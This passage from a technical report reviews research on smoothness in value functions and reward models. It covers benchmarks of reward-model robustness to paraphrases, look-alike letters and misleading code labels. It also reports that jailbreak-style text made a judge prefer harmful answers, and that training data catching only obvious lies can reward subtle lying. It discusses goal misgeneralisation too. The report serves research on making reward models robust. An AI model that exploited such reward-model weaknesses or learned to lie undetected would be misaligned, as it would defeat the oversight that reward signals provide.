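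Listing every state is impossible when positions are continuous, so Penedones and colleagues used successor features, which replace the visits with a few expected sums. They chose the discounted averages of the program's future horizontal and vertical positions. A program that starts just above a wall can only move along it or upwards, while one that starts just below can only move along it or downwards. Their average future positions therefore differ even though they start very close together.

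A second method trained a classifier to predict how many steps separated two states, then used the classifier's internal representation. TD learning had lower errors with either method than with the raw coordinates. A hand-made representation based on the known positions of the walls reduced the errors further and removed the leak. The successor features had to be learned by Monte Carlo regression, because learning them by TD would have made them leak through the wall too. Penedones and colleagues don't claim that these methods would work with more complex inputs, where a learned representation might discard something important.

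Travel time also depends on direction. A robot may drop off a ledge in one step but need 20 steps to climb back, and no Euclidean distance can equal both 1 and 20. Boock, Akgül and colleagues (2026), in *Hitting Time Isomorphism for Multi-Stage Planning with Foundation Policies*, instead use the displacement between two representations. They study the expected hitting time, which is the average number of steps a policy takes to reach a goal g from a state x, and prove that under certain conditions

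expected hitting time = (φ(g) − φ(x)) · ω_g

where φ is the encoder and ω_g is a vector for that goal. The main condition is that, for any action, the average next representation is a linear function of the current one. A second condition ensures that a suitable ω_g exists. Each step then moves the representation one unit along ω_g on average, so the displacement along ω_g counts the steps remaining. Movement in other directions doesn't count, just as a reward model's head ignores displacements at right angles to its weights.

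For planning, the algorithm that Boock and colleagues tested instead multiplies the Euclidean distance by exp(β(1 − cos ξ)), where ξ is the angle between the displacement and the goal's vector. With β at 0.1, as in their experiments, reversing a step changes its weighted distance by at most 22%, which isn't enough to represent the ledge.

Even so, this mild preference for direction may have helped. On a large maze task for a simulated four-legged robot, a planner that searched for routes through a graph of known states scored 65.2 with undirected distances and 73.8 with directed ones. These are averages over eight runs, with standard deviations of 13.5 and 6.2, so part of the difference could be chance. A simpler planner, which repeatedly picked a midpoint between the robot's current state and the goal, scored 55.8 with the same representation. Switching to the graph therefore accounted for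 about half of the total improvement from 55.8 to 73.8.

### Features that can fit sharp changes

Another remedy keeps the original coordinates but makes sharp changes easier for the network to learn. Yang and colleagues found that a four-layer network still fitted the optimal values in their zigzag problem poorly after 400 passes through the data. It also fitted poorly when they trained it directly on the correct values, so bootstrapping wasn't the only cause. Increasing the depth to 12 layers didn't help. The original network fitted the values better after 2,000 passes, so it could represent the function but learned the fine detail slowly.

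This tendency to learn smooth patterns first, called spectral bias, follows from the neural tangent kernel, which determines how an update at one input changes the outputs at others. In a sufficiently wide network, the error in each frequency component shrinks in proportion to exp(−ηλt), where t is the training time, η is the learning rate and λ is the kernel's strength at that frequency. In ordinary networks, λ falls rapidly as frequency rises. If λ is 100 times smaller for a fine pattern than for a broad one, more than 95% of the fine pattern's initial error remains when the broad pattern's error has fallen to 1% of its initial value. A jump at a wall includes very high frequencies, so a network will blur it if training stops early.

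Yang and colleagues replaced the network's first layer with Fourier features, which are sine waves of random combinations of the inputs. The modified network fitted the zigzag problem after 400 passes. On simulated robots, it matched an ordinary network's performance with a quarter of the updates on one walking task and a sixth on a four-legged running task. Most TD programs keep their targets stable by calculating them with a delayed copy of the network. Without that copy, ordinary networks failed on all eight robot tasks, while networks with Fourier features lost only a little performance on seven of them.

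The stability comes from a narrower kernel, so an update at one state affects its neighbours less. An adjustable frequency range controls the kernel's width, much like the length scale of a radial basis function kernel. But in map coordinates, the kernel narrows along the corridor as well as across the wall, so the network may need examples from more cells. Measuring distance in steps would separate the two sides of the wall without weakening generalisation along the corridor.

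### When enforced smoothness hurts

Developers sometimes have to learn the reward as well as the values. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from expert demonstrations, and a smoothness penalty can keep that function from fitting every detail of the experts' paths. In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024), five groups of experts crossed a grid from left to right by different routes, with 50 demonstrations per group. Without a penalty, the learned reward overfitted to the routes. With spectral normalisation as the penalty, the reward was simpler, but it lost the increase from left to right that reflected the experts' shared aim.

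A limit on slope doesn't distinguish the shared direction from the differences between routes. The paper's method, a causal invariance penalty, compares the groups and discourages the reward from relying on features that suit only some experts. It recovered the left-to-right increase. The evidence is a visual comparison of rewards on one small grid, so it shows that smoothing can erase a useful gradient but not how often it does.

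Smoothness fared better in their robot experiments. They learned a reward from ten demonstrations per robot, changed the robot's body mass, and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The table shows the true rewards those policies earned with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), one of three methods they tried.

| Simulated robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Causal invariance penalty |
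|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker2D | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The smoothness penalty greatly improved results on four robots but cut the reward by more than half on Humanoid. Across all three methods, it did better than no penalty in 11 of 15 comparisons. The researchers tuned the strength of each penalty separately for each robot, which gave both penalties an advantage over using none.

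### When enforced smoothness helps

Smoothness is most useful when the learned reward has sharp peaks that don't reflect the task. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) studies programs that imitate an expert without seeing the task's rewards. A network called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's actions from the program's, and the program gets a reward for actions that look like the expert's. If the discriminator memorises the demonstrations, the reward forms narrow peaks around them. Bootstrapping carries these peaks into the action values, and the policy overfits to them.

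The researchers compared versions with and without a gradient penalty on six simulated robots. Without the penalty, the programs earned almost no reward. Spectral normalisation helped slightly and adding random noise to the discriminator's labels helped much more, but even with both, the programs performed far worse than the expert. With the gradient penalty, they came close to the expert's performance. These programs were off-policy, meaning they also learned from actions taken by earlier versions of their policy. An on-policy version, which learned only from its current policy's actions, could reach peak performance without the penalty, although the penalty gave the best result on Humanoid.

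The title overstates how essential the penalty is. Blondé and colleagues acknowledge that a later study of more than 500,000 trained programs found that common ways to reduce overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, often worked about as well. They reply that these methods also make a network smoother, though less directly. That is plausible, but it makes the benefit of smoothness hard to separate from that of less overfitting.

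In *Dreaming Smoothly and Sample Efficiently with Gradient Penalized Latent Dynamics* (May 2026), Sonigra and Kumar applied a gradient penalty to a program's model of its environment instead of to its reward. They used DreamerV3, which learns to predict what happens next in a latent space and trains its policy on the predicted sequences. The penalty makes small changes in the model's inputs less likely to cause large changes in the latent state it infers. This suits a walking robot, whose body moves only a little from one moment to the next.

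After a million steps, the penalty had raised scores by an average of 17.7% across 18 simulated control tasks, and by 34.6% on six harder movement tasks. Both averages were heavily affected by one hopping task, whose score rose from 82 to 197, although the original program's scores on it had a standard deviation of 79. Without that task, the average gains fall to about 10% and 13%. Only one of the 18 tasks got worse, by 4%, but most of the gains were modest. The gains were smaller when the program learned from images.

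A penalty that weakened during training worked better than one that stayed strong. Sonigra and Kumar suggest that smoothing helps most while data are scarce and can become too restrictive once the model fits well. They also warn that the method may be less suitable for environments dominated by sudden changes.

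## Reward models tested on paraphrases and small errors

A reward model is oversensitive if its score changes when an edit leaves the response equally good, and insensitive if its score stays the same when an edit makes the response wrong. In the paracetamol example, an oversensitive model would give the paraphrase a lower score, while an insensitive one would score the answer that says 40 grams as highly as the one that says 4.

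Making a model smoother in every direction reduces oversensitivity but increases insensitivity, because it shrinks important score differences along with unimportant ones. Reducing sensitivity only in the unimportant directions can avoid this. Suppose the head's weights are (10, 20), and the paraphrase is displaced from the approved answer by (0.1, 0) and the 40-gram answer by (0, −0.1). The paraphrase then scores 1 point higher than the approved answer, and the 40-gram answer scores 2 points lower. Changing the weights to (0, 20) would remove the first difference and keep the second. But this works only if the encoder represents a change of wording and a change of dose as displacements in different directions.

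Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, measure the two faults separately. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two responses scores higher by more than a tolerance ε. Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses score within ε of each other. They analyse a simple model in which quality comes in levels, and each score equals the right level plus an error of up to half a level, with all errors equally likely. If ε is a fraction of the gap between neighbouring levels, then

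specificity = ε(2 − ε)

discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

Halving every score while keeping the tolerance fixed doubles ε, so each row of this table describes a model twice as smooth as the one above it.

| ε | Equally good pairs treated as equal | Pairs one level apart ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36% | 98% |
| 0.4 | 64% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 68% |

Tests of real reward models differ in what they count as a small edit. Two responses can be close in wording, in meaning, or in the reward model's representation space. Only closeness in representation space is directly relevant to whether a model is smooth. If the encoder places a paraphrase far from the original, even a very smooth head can score the two very differently.

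### Edits that should not change the ranking

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 transformations to the inputs of RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model has to score the better of two responses higher. Nine of the transformations insert the text into fixed templates, for example by adding quotation marks or a random web link, or by encoding the prompt in a simple cipher. Ten imitate noise that might occur in practice, such as typos, paraphrases written by a language model, and letters replaced by look-alikes from other alphabets. The other nine target code, mathematics or safety.

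Wu and colleagues tested ten of the highest-ranked public models from December 2024. Seven had heads and between 3 and 27 billion parameters. The other three had 8 or 70 billion parameters and were generative judges, which are language models that read both responses and name the better one. They compared rankings instead of raw scores because an edit such as adding quotation marks might make a response slightly worse but should affect both responses equally. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of four models ranked correctly before and after some of the edits.

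| Edit | Skywork 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork 27B | Skywork-Critic 70B (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92 → 91 | 89 → 89 | 85 → 82 | 93 → 92 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 83 → 68 | 92 → 82 |
| Look-alike letters | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 83 → 63 | 92 → 59 |
| Answer formats swapped, in mathematics | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 91 → 71 | 97 → 83 |
| Correct code labelled "bad", wrong code "good" | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 80 → 39 | 99 → 42 |

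Guessing would give 50% accuracy. With the misleading labels, which are comments that don't change what the code does, eight of the ten models fell below that, and the lowest reached 10%. One model with 8 billion parameters fell from 92% to 19% when the prompt was written in a cipher. A judge with 70 billion parameters fell from 91% to 8% when the prompt included text designed to talk chatbots out of their safety rules, so it nearly always ranked the harmful answer above the refusal. Random errors in the scores would only pull accuracy towards 50%, so an accuracy well below that means the edit consistently pushes the scores in the wrong direction.

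Some edits raised accuracy, such as adding a random Twitter handle, which took one model from 71% to 80%. The edits also changed how the models ranked by accuracy. Of the models with a head, the one that was most accurate on the original inputs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations. Wu and colleagues note that some edits changed the scores drastically without lowering accuracy much, so the drops in accuracy understate how unstable the scores are.

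These edits are close to the originals in meaning, but some change it enough that part of the lost accuracy may be justified. For three of the noisy transformations, the researchers required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 according to a separate encoder, which doesn't rule out real changes in meaning. In their examples, deleting one word turns a statement about common ocean animals into one about common animals, and converting text to speech and back turns "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark". When letters are replaced with look-alikes, a person sees the same text, but the model receives different tokens, and its encoder may place the two versions far apart. The large drops in accuracy for these edits therefore don't show that the score changes steeply over short distances in the embedding space.

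*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives an example in which rewording two responses reversed a reward model's preference. A user writes that they feel much better when they get drunk. One response suggests deep breathing or mindfulness instead of alcohol, while the other is glad that the user enjoys drinking. The reward model scored the first response higher. The researchers then had GPT-4o reword both responses without changing their advice, repeatedly rewriting the words that most influenced the scores until the model scored the second response higher. Because they searched for a reversal, the example shows that such paraphrases exist but not how common they are. The new wording is also breezier, opening with "Wow" and calling alcohol the user's "go-to", and a rater might reasonably mind that tone.

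Oversensitivity can also affect answers that mean different things but are equally good. Viswanathan and colleagues used a prompt that asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. An early Skywork reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3, which was lower than the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, who didn't win. On a set of questions with several right answers, four reward models had a discriminative ability of 93% to 99% but a specificity of only 35% to 45%, with a tolerance of a tenth of the spread in scores. The usual benchmarks assume that one response is always better, so a model can do very well on them and still give different scores to equally good answers.

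### Small errors that should change the score

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one wrong word hardly affects a reward model's score. The correct response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong response replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A third response repeats the error and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

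| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct | 4.48 |
| One wrong word | 4.47 |
| Same error, longer | 4.66 |

Correcting the error raises the score by 0.01 points, while adding the extra clause raises it by 0.19. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these differences correspond to 50.2% of raters preferring the correct answer to the short wrong one, and 45.5% preferring it to the long wrong one.

RM-Bench contains 1,327 prompts, each with a right and a wrong response. Only the 129 chat prompts rely on factual errors inserted into otherwise similar answers. In mathematics and code, the two responses are separate attempts by GPT-4o at the same problem, so they can differ in many ways. Each safety pair contains a refusal and an answer, which are very different. The overall average therefore doesn't measure how well a model detects tiny edits. A Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, the best on average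 in 2024, ranked 95.7% of the safety comparisons correctly, 69.5% in chat, 60.6% in mathematics and 54.5% in code.

To separate substance from style, the researchers prepared three versions of each response: short, long, and long with Markdown formatting. They compared every version of the right response with every version of the wrong one. The table gives the results for four of their models and for two that Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained on preference pairs in the ordinary way in *DynaCF*. "Richer" means longer, or formatted where the other response is plain.

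| Model | Right response richer | Same style | Wrong response richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B, 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-Reward 340B, 2024 | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Eurus-RM 7B, 2024 | 87.2% | 70.2% | 40.2% |
| SOLAR-Instruct 10.7B, 2024 | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, 2026 | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, 2026 | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% |

When the style favours the wrong response, most of these models perform at or below chance. Style alone moves the Skywork model's accuracy by 42 points. SOLAR has the opposite bias and does best when the right response is the plainer one. The two models from 2026 follow the same pattern as the older ones, but they are small, so their results don't show how well the strongest current reward models would do.

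Length and formatting make a reward model look both oversensitive to harmless edits and insensitive to errors. If the head gives a large weight to a direction that tracks length and a small weight to one that tracks accuracy, adding a harmless sentence raises the score more than a serious error lowers it. Shrinking both weights by the same factor would not change any ranking in the table.

The two faults can also occur separately. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested two process reward models, which score the steps of a solution. Rephrasing a solution or changing its length moved the score by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases, but many solutions with corrupted reasoning kept high scores. One of the models also mostly failed to give lower scores to solutions that belonged to a different question.

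### Training a model to ignore paraphrases

Wu and colleagues' remedy is to penalise a reward model for giving different scores to a response and its paraphrase. They trained on numerical ratings instead of preference pairs. For a prompt x, a response y with rating s, and a paraphrase ỹ, the loss is

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

where α sets the strength of the penalty and was 10 in most of their experiments. Suppose a response with a rating of 4 scores 4.2 and its paraphrase scores 3.6. The first term is 0.04 and the second is 3.6. If the researchers had only added the paraphrase to the training data with the same rating, the total loss would have been 0.2, so there would have been much less pressure to make the scores agree.

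This penalty is more selective than a limit on the head's Lipschitz constant. For a linear head with weights u, the second term equals α(u · (h − h̃))², where h and h̃ are the representations of a response and its paraphrase. It therefore penalises only the component of u along h − h̃. With weights of (10, 20) and a paraphrase displaced by (0.1, 0), it pushes the first weight towards zero and doesn't affect the second. Training can also reduce the penalty by changing the encoder so that paraphrases lie closer together. Wu and colleagues compared scores, not representations, so their results don't show whether training changed the head, the encoder or both.

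The table shows how the penalty affects accuracy in the four parts of RewardBench. In each cell, the left number comes from ordinary training and the right number from training with the penalty.

| Subset | Original inputs | Transformed inputs | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.3 → 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 16.6 → 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.2 → 5.8 |
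| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 → 15.8 |

On Chat Hard, where the better response is harder to identify, the penalty roughly halved the drop in accuracy from original to transformed inputs. But more than half of that improvement came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original inputs, while accuracy on the transformed inputs rose by 3.6 points. The drop on paraphrases alone only shrank from 6.6 points to 6.4. Most of the gain came from other transformations that the model had never seen in training, which Wu and colleagues rightly find remarkable.

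Accuracy on the original inputs fell in all four subsets, as we would expect if the penalty had also made the model less sensitive to some real differences in quality. Wu and colleagues give more weight to accuracy on the transformed inputs, because they suspect that overfitting inflates scores on the original benchmark. But both versions of the model were trained on the same ratings, which were separate from RewardBench, so overfitting to the benchmark is a less natural explanation for the difference between them. The penalty did have practical benefits. For instance, when each model picked the best of 64 responses, a judge preferred the penalised model's choices more often than the ordinary model's.

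The method assumes that someone knows which changes preserve a response's value. Wu and colleagues told a language model to keep the meaning completely the same when paraphrasing, and checked a small sample by hand. If the model sometimes turns "no more than 4 grams" into "about 4 grams", the displacement will have a component along the direction that tracks the safety of the dose, and the penalty will also shrink the reward model's weight on that direction. Even a paraphrase that keeps the meaning exactly can change a response's value, since a reworded poem may no longer rhyme and a reworded quotation from a law no longer gives the law's exact words.

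*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) avoids part of this problem by rewording the instruction instead of the thing being scored. It studies models that judge how much progress a robot has made on a task described in words. During training, it penalises variance in the scores across verified paraphrases of the instruction. The robot's movements stay the same, so its true progress does too, provided that the paraphrases describe the same task. With this penalty, both consistency and accuracy improved substantially. Averaging the scores over several paraphrases after training helped only partly, and required running the model several times for each judgement.

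### Training on contrasting edits

A reward model can also learn from both edits that should change its score and edits that shouldn't. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such method, called Crome. A language model first lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites a response to be better or worse on one of them, changing as little else as possible. The reward model trains on each original and its rewrite as an ordinary preference pair.

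For edits that shouldn't matter, Crome takes two responses and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither response answers the new question, so the pair counts as a tie. The penalty for a tie depends on the gap Δ between the two scores:

−½ [ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)]

where σ is the logistic function. The penalty has its minimum of 0.69 when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are 2 points apart. If one of the responses is longer or better formatted, the model can't lower this penalty without giving less weight to length or formatting.

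The paracetamol answer with 4 grams should score much higher than the one with 40 grams when the question is about paracetamol, but the two should score the same when the question is about a bicycle puncture. A linear head applies the same weights for both questions. The encoder, which reads the question together with the response, therefore has to separate the two doses along the direction of the head's weights for the paracetamol question but not for the puncture question.

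With Gemma-2-9B as the base model and a Bradley-Terry head, Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 79.1% to 85.5%. RRM, an earlier method that also uses responses to other questions, reached 83.5%. Most of Crome's advantage over RRM came from the safety subset. On Chat Hard, the subset closest to a test of subtle errors, Crome scored 65.8%, above ordinary training's 58.9% but below RRM's 69.2%.

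Crome also made models more robust without the loss of accuracy that came with Wu and colleagues' penalty. In one comparison, average accuracy on a reconstruction of reWordBench rose from 60.0% to 67.9%, and accuracy on the original RewardBench inputs rose from 80.6% to 85.2%. The two papers use different base models and training data, so this doesn't prove that contrasting edits are better than a paraphrase penalty. But within Crome, versions trained on both kinds of pair did better than a version trained only on the edits that should change the score.

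Srivastava and colleagues also tried using paraphrases as ties, and warn that rewriting a response can accidentally change its content. Pairing responses with an unrelated question avoids that risk. But Crome still relies on a language model to identify which qualities matter and to change one without changing the others. If the language model misses a quality, none of the edits will train the reward model to take it into account.

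DynaCF, a method by Liu, Miao and colleagues, uses edited responses to weight each existing preference pair in reward model training. Before training, simple rules produce versions of the chosen response with different formatting, tone or length, and checks ensure that details such as numbers stay the same. During training, the method measures how much these edits change the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores. If removing the formatting shrinks a gap of 1 point to 0.4, the pair's weight falls from 1 to 0.4. If an edit reverses the preference, the weight falls further, but never below 0.1.

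On RM-Bench, this raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model from 41.3% to 50.0% when the wrong response had the richer style, and from 74.4% to 78.2% when the styles matched. Accuracy when the right response was richer stayed at about 91%. The method worked only when it kept measuring sensitivity during training. Weights calculated before training made the model worse than no weights, probably because the model hadn't yet learned the shortcuts the weights were meant to counter.

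Viswanathan and colleagues instead change the scores after training. They run a reward model several times with a few of its internal units switched off at random, and use the variation to estimate which scores are too close to tell apart. They group responses with such scores and give them all the same score, one point higher than the group below. Scores therefore change in steps, rather than gradually as they do under a Lipschitz limit.

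For the GRM reward model, grouping raised specificity from 41.4% to 78.5% but lowered discriminative ability from 97.0% to 82.6%. For the early Skywork model, specificity rose less, from 42.4% to 52.5%, and discriminative ability fell less, from 99.2% to 97.4%. Grouping can remove a false difference between equally good answers, but it can't correct the order when a wrong answer scores above a right one. It also needs some human knowledge of which answers are equally good, since the researchers set its thresholds with 13 prompts they had written and labelled by hand.

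### Nearness inside the reward model

None of these results includes the distance between two responses in the reward model's representation space. A direct test of smoothness would divide each change in score by the distance between the two representations, as Zhang and colleagues did for images. For a good reward model, this ratio should be low for paraphrases and high for errors.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* comes closer to this report's question because it examines the model's internal vectors. The researchers trained a small classifier to recognise pairs whose ranking had flipped after an edit that kept the meaning. Given the raw vectors, the classifier could barely tell flipped pairs from ordinary ones. It did much better with the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a much longer list of features, mostly zeros. The researchers then corrected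 many of the rankings, without retraining the reward model, by suppressing the features that the edits had activated too strongly.

One explanation is that the edits move the representation only slightly, but along a few directions in which the score is steep. The classifier's difficulty doesn't show that the movement is small, though, because two groups can be hard to separate even if each edit moves its response a long way. The vectors were also averages over all the tokens in a response, whereas the head usually uses only the last one. A flip can also happen without a steep slope, since if two responses score only 0.1 points apart, a change in the gap of slightly more than that can reverse their order.

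In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept each reward model fixed and trained classifiers on its last-token representation, which the reward head takes as input. The classifiers predicted labels such as correct or incorrect, and succinct or verbose. For Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy was 72.1% on correctness and 82.2% on verbosity. Three different reward models scored exactly 82.2% on verbosity, and five scored exactly 90.9% on a similar test of complexity, so the classifiers may often have just picked the more common label. The higher score on verbosity is therefore weak evidence that verbosity is easier to predict from the representation than correctness.

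Huo and colleagues also measure how far a response's representation lies from the centre of each group of labelled examples. They interpret a short distance to the groups for correctness, for instance, as a sign that the score depends on correctness. That doesn't follow for a linear head, which can give zero weight to the direction that separates correct from incorrect responses. To find out whether the score depends on correctness, we would have to compare that direction with the head's weights.

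## Distinctions the representation lost or training never drew

A reward model can miss a difference in quality between two responses because its encoder represents them identically, because the difference is tiny compared with the rest of the representation, or because the training data never showed which of several differences mattered. More ratings can't fix the first problem, and they help with the other two only if they are the right kind.

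### Two inputs with one representation

Suppose an encoder represents a response by averaging a fixed vector for each of its words. "Take 4 grams, not 40" and "Take 40 grams, not 4" contain the same words, so they have the same representation. A head receives only that representation, so any head, linear or not, gives the two answers the same score. Even if 90% of raters prefer the safe answer, the model predicts 50%, however many ratings it trains on. Its average penalty on this pair is 0.69, compared with 0.33 for a model that predicts 90%. Similarly, when an encoder that exactly matches a bisimulation metric merges states that differ only in the colour of a box, no head can score those states differently.

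Language models rarely give two different texts exactly the same representation. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that transformers, the networks behind these models, give different inputs different representations. In billions of tests on six language models, they found no two inputs that shared a representation, and they could reconstruct the exact input text from a model's internal vectors. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the main results cover the last-token representation in models that process text from left to right, and hold with probability 1 when the starting weights come from a continuous random distribution. A reward head usually reads that same last-token vector. If two responses do get identical representations, the cause is more likely a step before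 encoding, such as truncating long responses to a fixed number of tokens.

The proof guarantees that two representations differ, but they may differ only slightly or in a way that a linear head can't use. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for a hard question and 0 for an easy one, and another is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. Raters want long answers to hard questions and short answers to easy ones. All four combinations have different representations, but the hard question requires a positive weight on length and the easy question a negative one, so no linear head can rank both pairs of answers correctly. The encoder would have to add a coordinate for whether the length suits the question.

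### Opposites that look alike

Sentence encoders often place statements with opposite meanings close together. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, using a questionnaire on human values. It measures 19 values, such as conformity and self-direction, with three statements for each. Each statement describes a person, such as someone who finds it important to form views independently, and respondents rate how much they resemble that person. Their scores on conformity and self-direction are negatively correlated.

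Raw embeddings of such statements rarely correlate negatively. Pellert and colleagues attribute this to general features of language that the statements share, which make all their vectors similar. Their correction, called SQuID, subtracts the average embedding of all 57 statements from each statement's embedding. Suppose a statement about conformity is at (10, 1), one about self-direction is at (10, −1), and the average is (10, 0). The cosine similarity between the two is 0.98 before the correction and −1 afterwards.

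With the best of the five encoders tested, the corrected correlations between values closely followed those in human answers from 49 countries. Across the 171 pairs of values, the two sets correlated at 0.74, so the embeddings explained 55% of the variation in the human data. The method also widened the range of correlations between statements on three personality questionnaires, from 0.23 to 0.92 on one of them with the same encoder.

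The wider range is weak evidence that an encoder represents opposites. After the subtraction the vectors add up to zero, so some pairs must point in opposing directions, even if all the questionnaire items are paraphrases of each other. The match with human answers is better evidence, but the questionnaire and the theory behind it are public, so the encoders may have seen them in training. Pellert and colleagues doubt that this matters much.

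Subtracting the average does not change any ranking a linear head produces, because it changes every score by the same amount. It changes which statements are near each other by angle, but not the displacements between them. The two statements in the example are 2 apart before and after the subtraction.

A displacement that is short compared with others can hurt such a head. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) examines models that match written descriptions to sounds. Adding or removing a negation moved the text embedding only 0.30 times as far as replacing one sound with another in one family of models, and 0.12 times as far in another model. Yet a short displacement can be easy to detect. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) found 13 coordinates that strongly distinguish negated sentences from their originals in BERT, an older language model.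 A head could give those coordinates large weights, but it needs rated pairs that differ in negation to learn those weights. A shortage of such pairs may be one reason why reward models do poorly on single-word errors.

### Features that always coincide

Steven Byrnes points out in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that a penalty for lying is in practice the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, because it applies only when someone catches the lie. Yet the first seems like a good idea and the second like a bad one.

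Suppose one coordinate of a representation is 1 if the response contains a lie, and another is 1 if the lie is obvious enough for a rater to notice. If the training data contain only obvious lies, the two coordinates are always equal, and these three heads fit the ratings equally well:

| Head's weights | Honest response (0, 0) | Obvious lie (1, 1) | Subtle lie (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | 0 | −2 | −2 |
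| (−1, −1) | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| (0, −2) | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The head that training produces then depends on the representation. Gradient descent from zero changes both weights equally and arrives at (−1, −1). If the second coordinate for an obvious lie were 3 instead of 1, each step would change the second weight three times as much as the first. Training the head to score obvious lies at −2 would then produce the weights (−0.2, −0.6), and a subtle lie would lower the score by only 0.2 points.

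More ratings of the same kind can make this worse. If raters missed subtle lies in the data, they will have preferred some of them to the alternative responses, and the ratings will favour the head with weights (0, −2). The data can support a penalty on all lies only if somebody checks responses carefully enough to catch the subtle ones.

A program can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which a program was rewarded in a video game only for collecting a coin. In training, collecting the coin nearly always coincided with reaching the end of the level. The program learned to go to the end of the level, which was the wrong goal once the coin was somewhere else. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a program learns a goal that fits its training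 but is wrong in use. The term is still somewhat loose. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that one early paper formally defines goal-directed behaviour but not how low the true reward must be for a case to count as goal misgeneralisation.

A few counterexamples in training may not be enough to prevent this. If the coin is elsewhere in one level out of a thousand, a program that always heads for the end can still collect 99.9% of the coins, so training that maximises average reward does little to change its behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests training that minimises the program's worst regret, where regret is the gap between the reward it earns in a level and the best reward possible there. A program that ignores the coin has high regret in the unusual levels, however rare they are. The resulting programs were more robust than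 those trained on average reward. They still sometimes pursued the wrong goal, though less so with more advanced versions of the method.

### What the data leave undetermined

Even unlimited data may not determine the reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, group together reward functions that would produce exactly the same data. The data can identify which group contains the true reward function, but not which member it is.

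This ambiguity is harmless if every member of the group gives the same result in the intended use. For instance, the unknown constant in each prompt's scores matters only when a developer compares answers to different prompts.

Two reward functions can also disagree about individual steps and still recommend the same behaviour. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that the best policies stay the same if the reward for moving from state s to state s′ changes by

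γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ assigns any number to each state (and zero to states where the task ends). Suppose Φ is 10 in one room and 0 everywhere else, and γ is 0.9. Entering the room then earns an extra 9 points. Leaving on the next step costs an extra 10, which is worth 9 at the time of entry, so the detour gains nothing.

Other ambiguities are harmless only in the environment that produced the data. Skalse and colleagues point out that the reward for a transition that can't occur can take any value without affecting the expected rewards. If the coin is always at the end of the level, a reward for the coin and a reward for reaching the end lead to the same best policy, but the best policies differ once the coin moves.

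They also prove that a quantity is at least as ambiguous as whatever it is calculated from. For the same reason, no head can recover a distinction that its encoder has discarded. Their results assume finite, fully observable environments and unlimited data, so a developer with limited ratings faces at least as much ambiguity.

### Whether richer representations help

A richer representation lets a head score two previously merged inputs differently. It doesn't show which of two coinciding features matters, and it may add more features that coincide with them. It also can't make raters agree. Suppose three raters rank the responses a, b and c:

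| Rater's order | a or b? | b or c? | c or a? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a | b | a |
| b, c, a | b | b | c |
| c, a, b | a | c | c |
| Majority | a | b | c |

Each rater's preferences are consistent, but the majority prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. This is called a Condorcet cycle. No set of scores can reproduce it, because a would have to score higher than itself.

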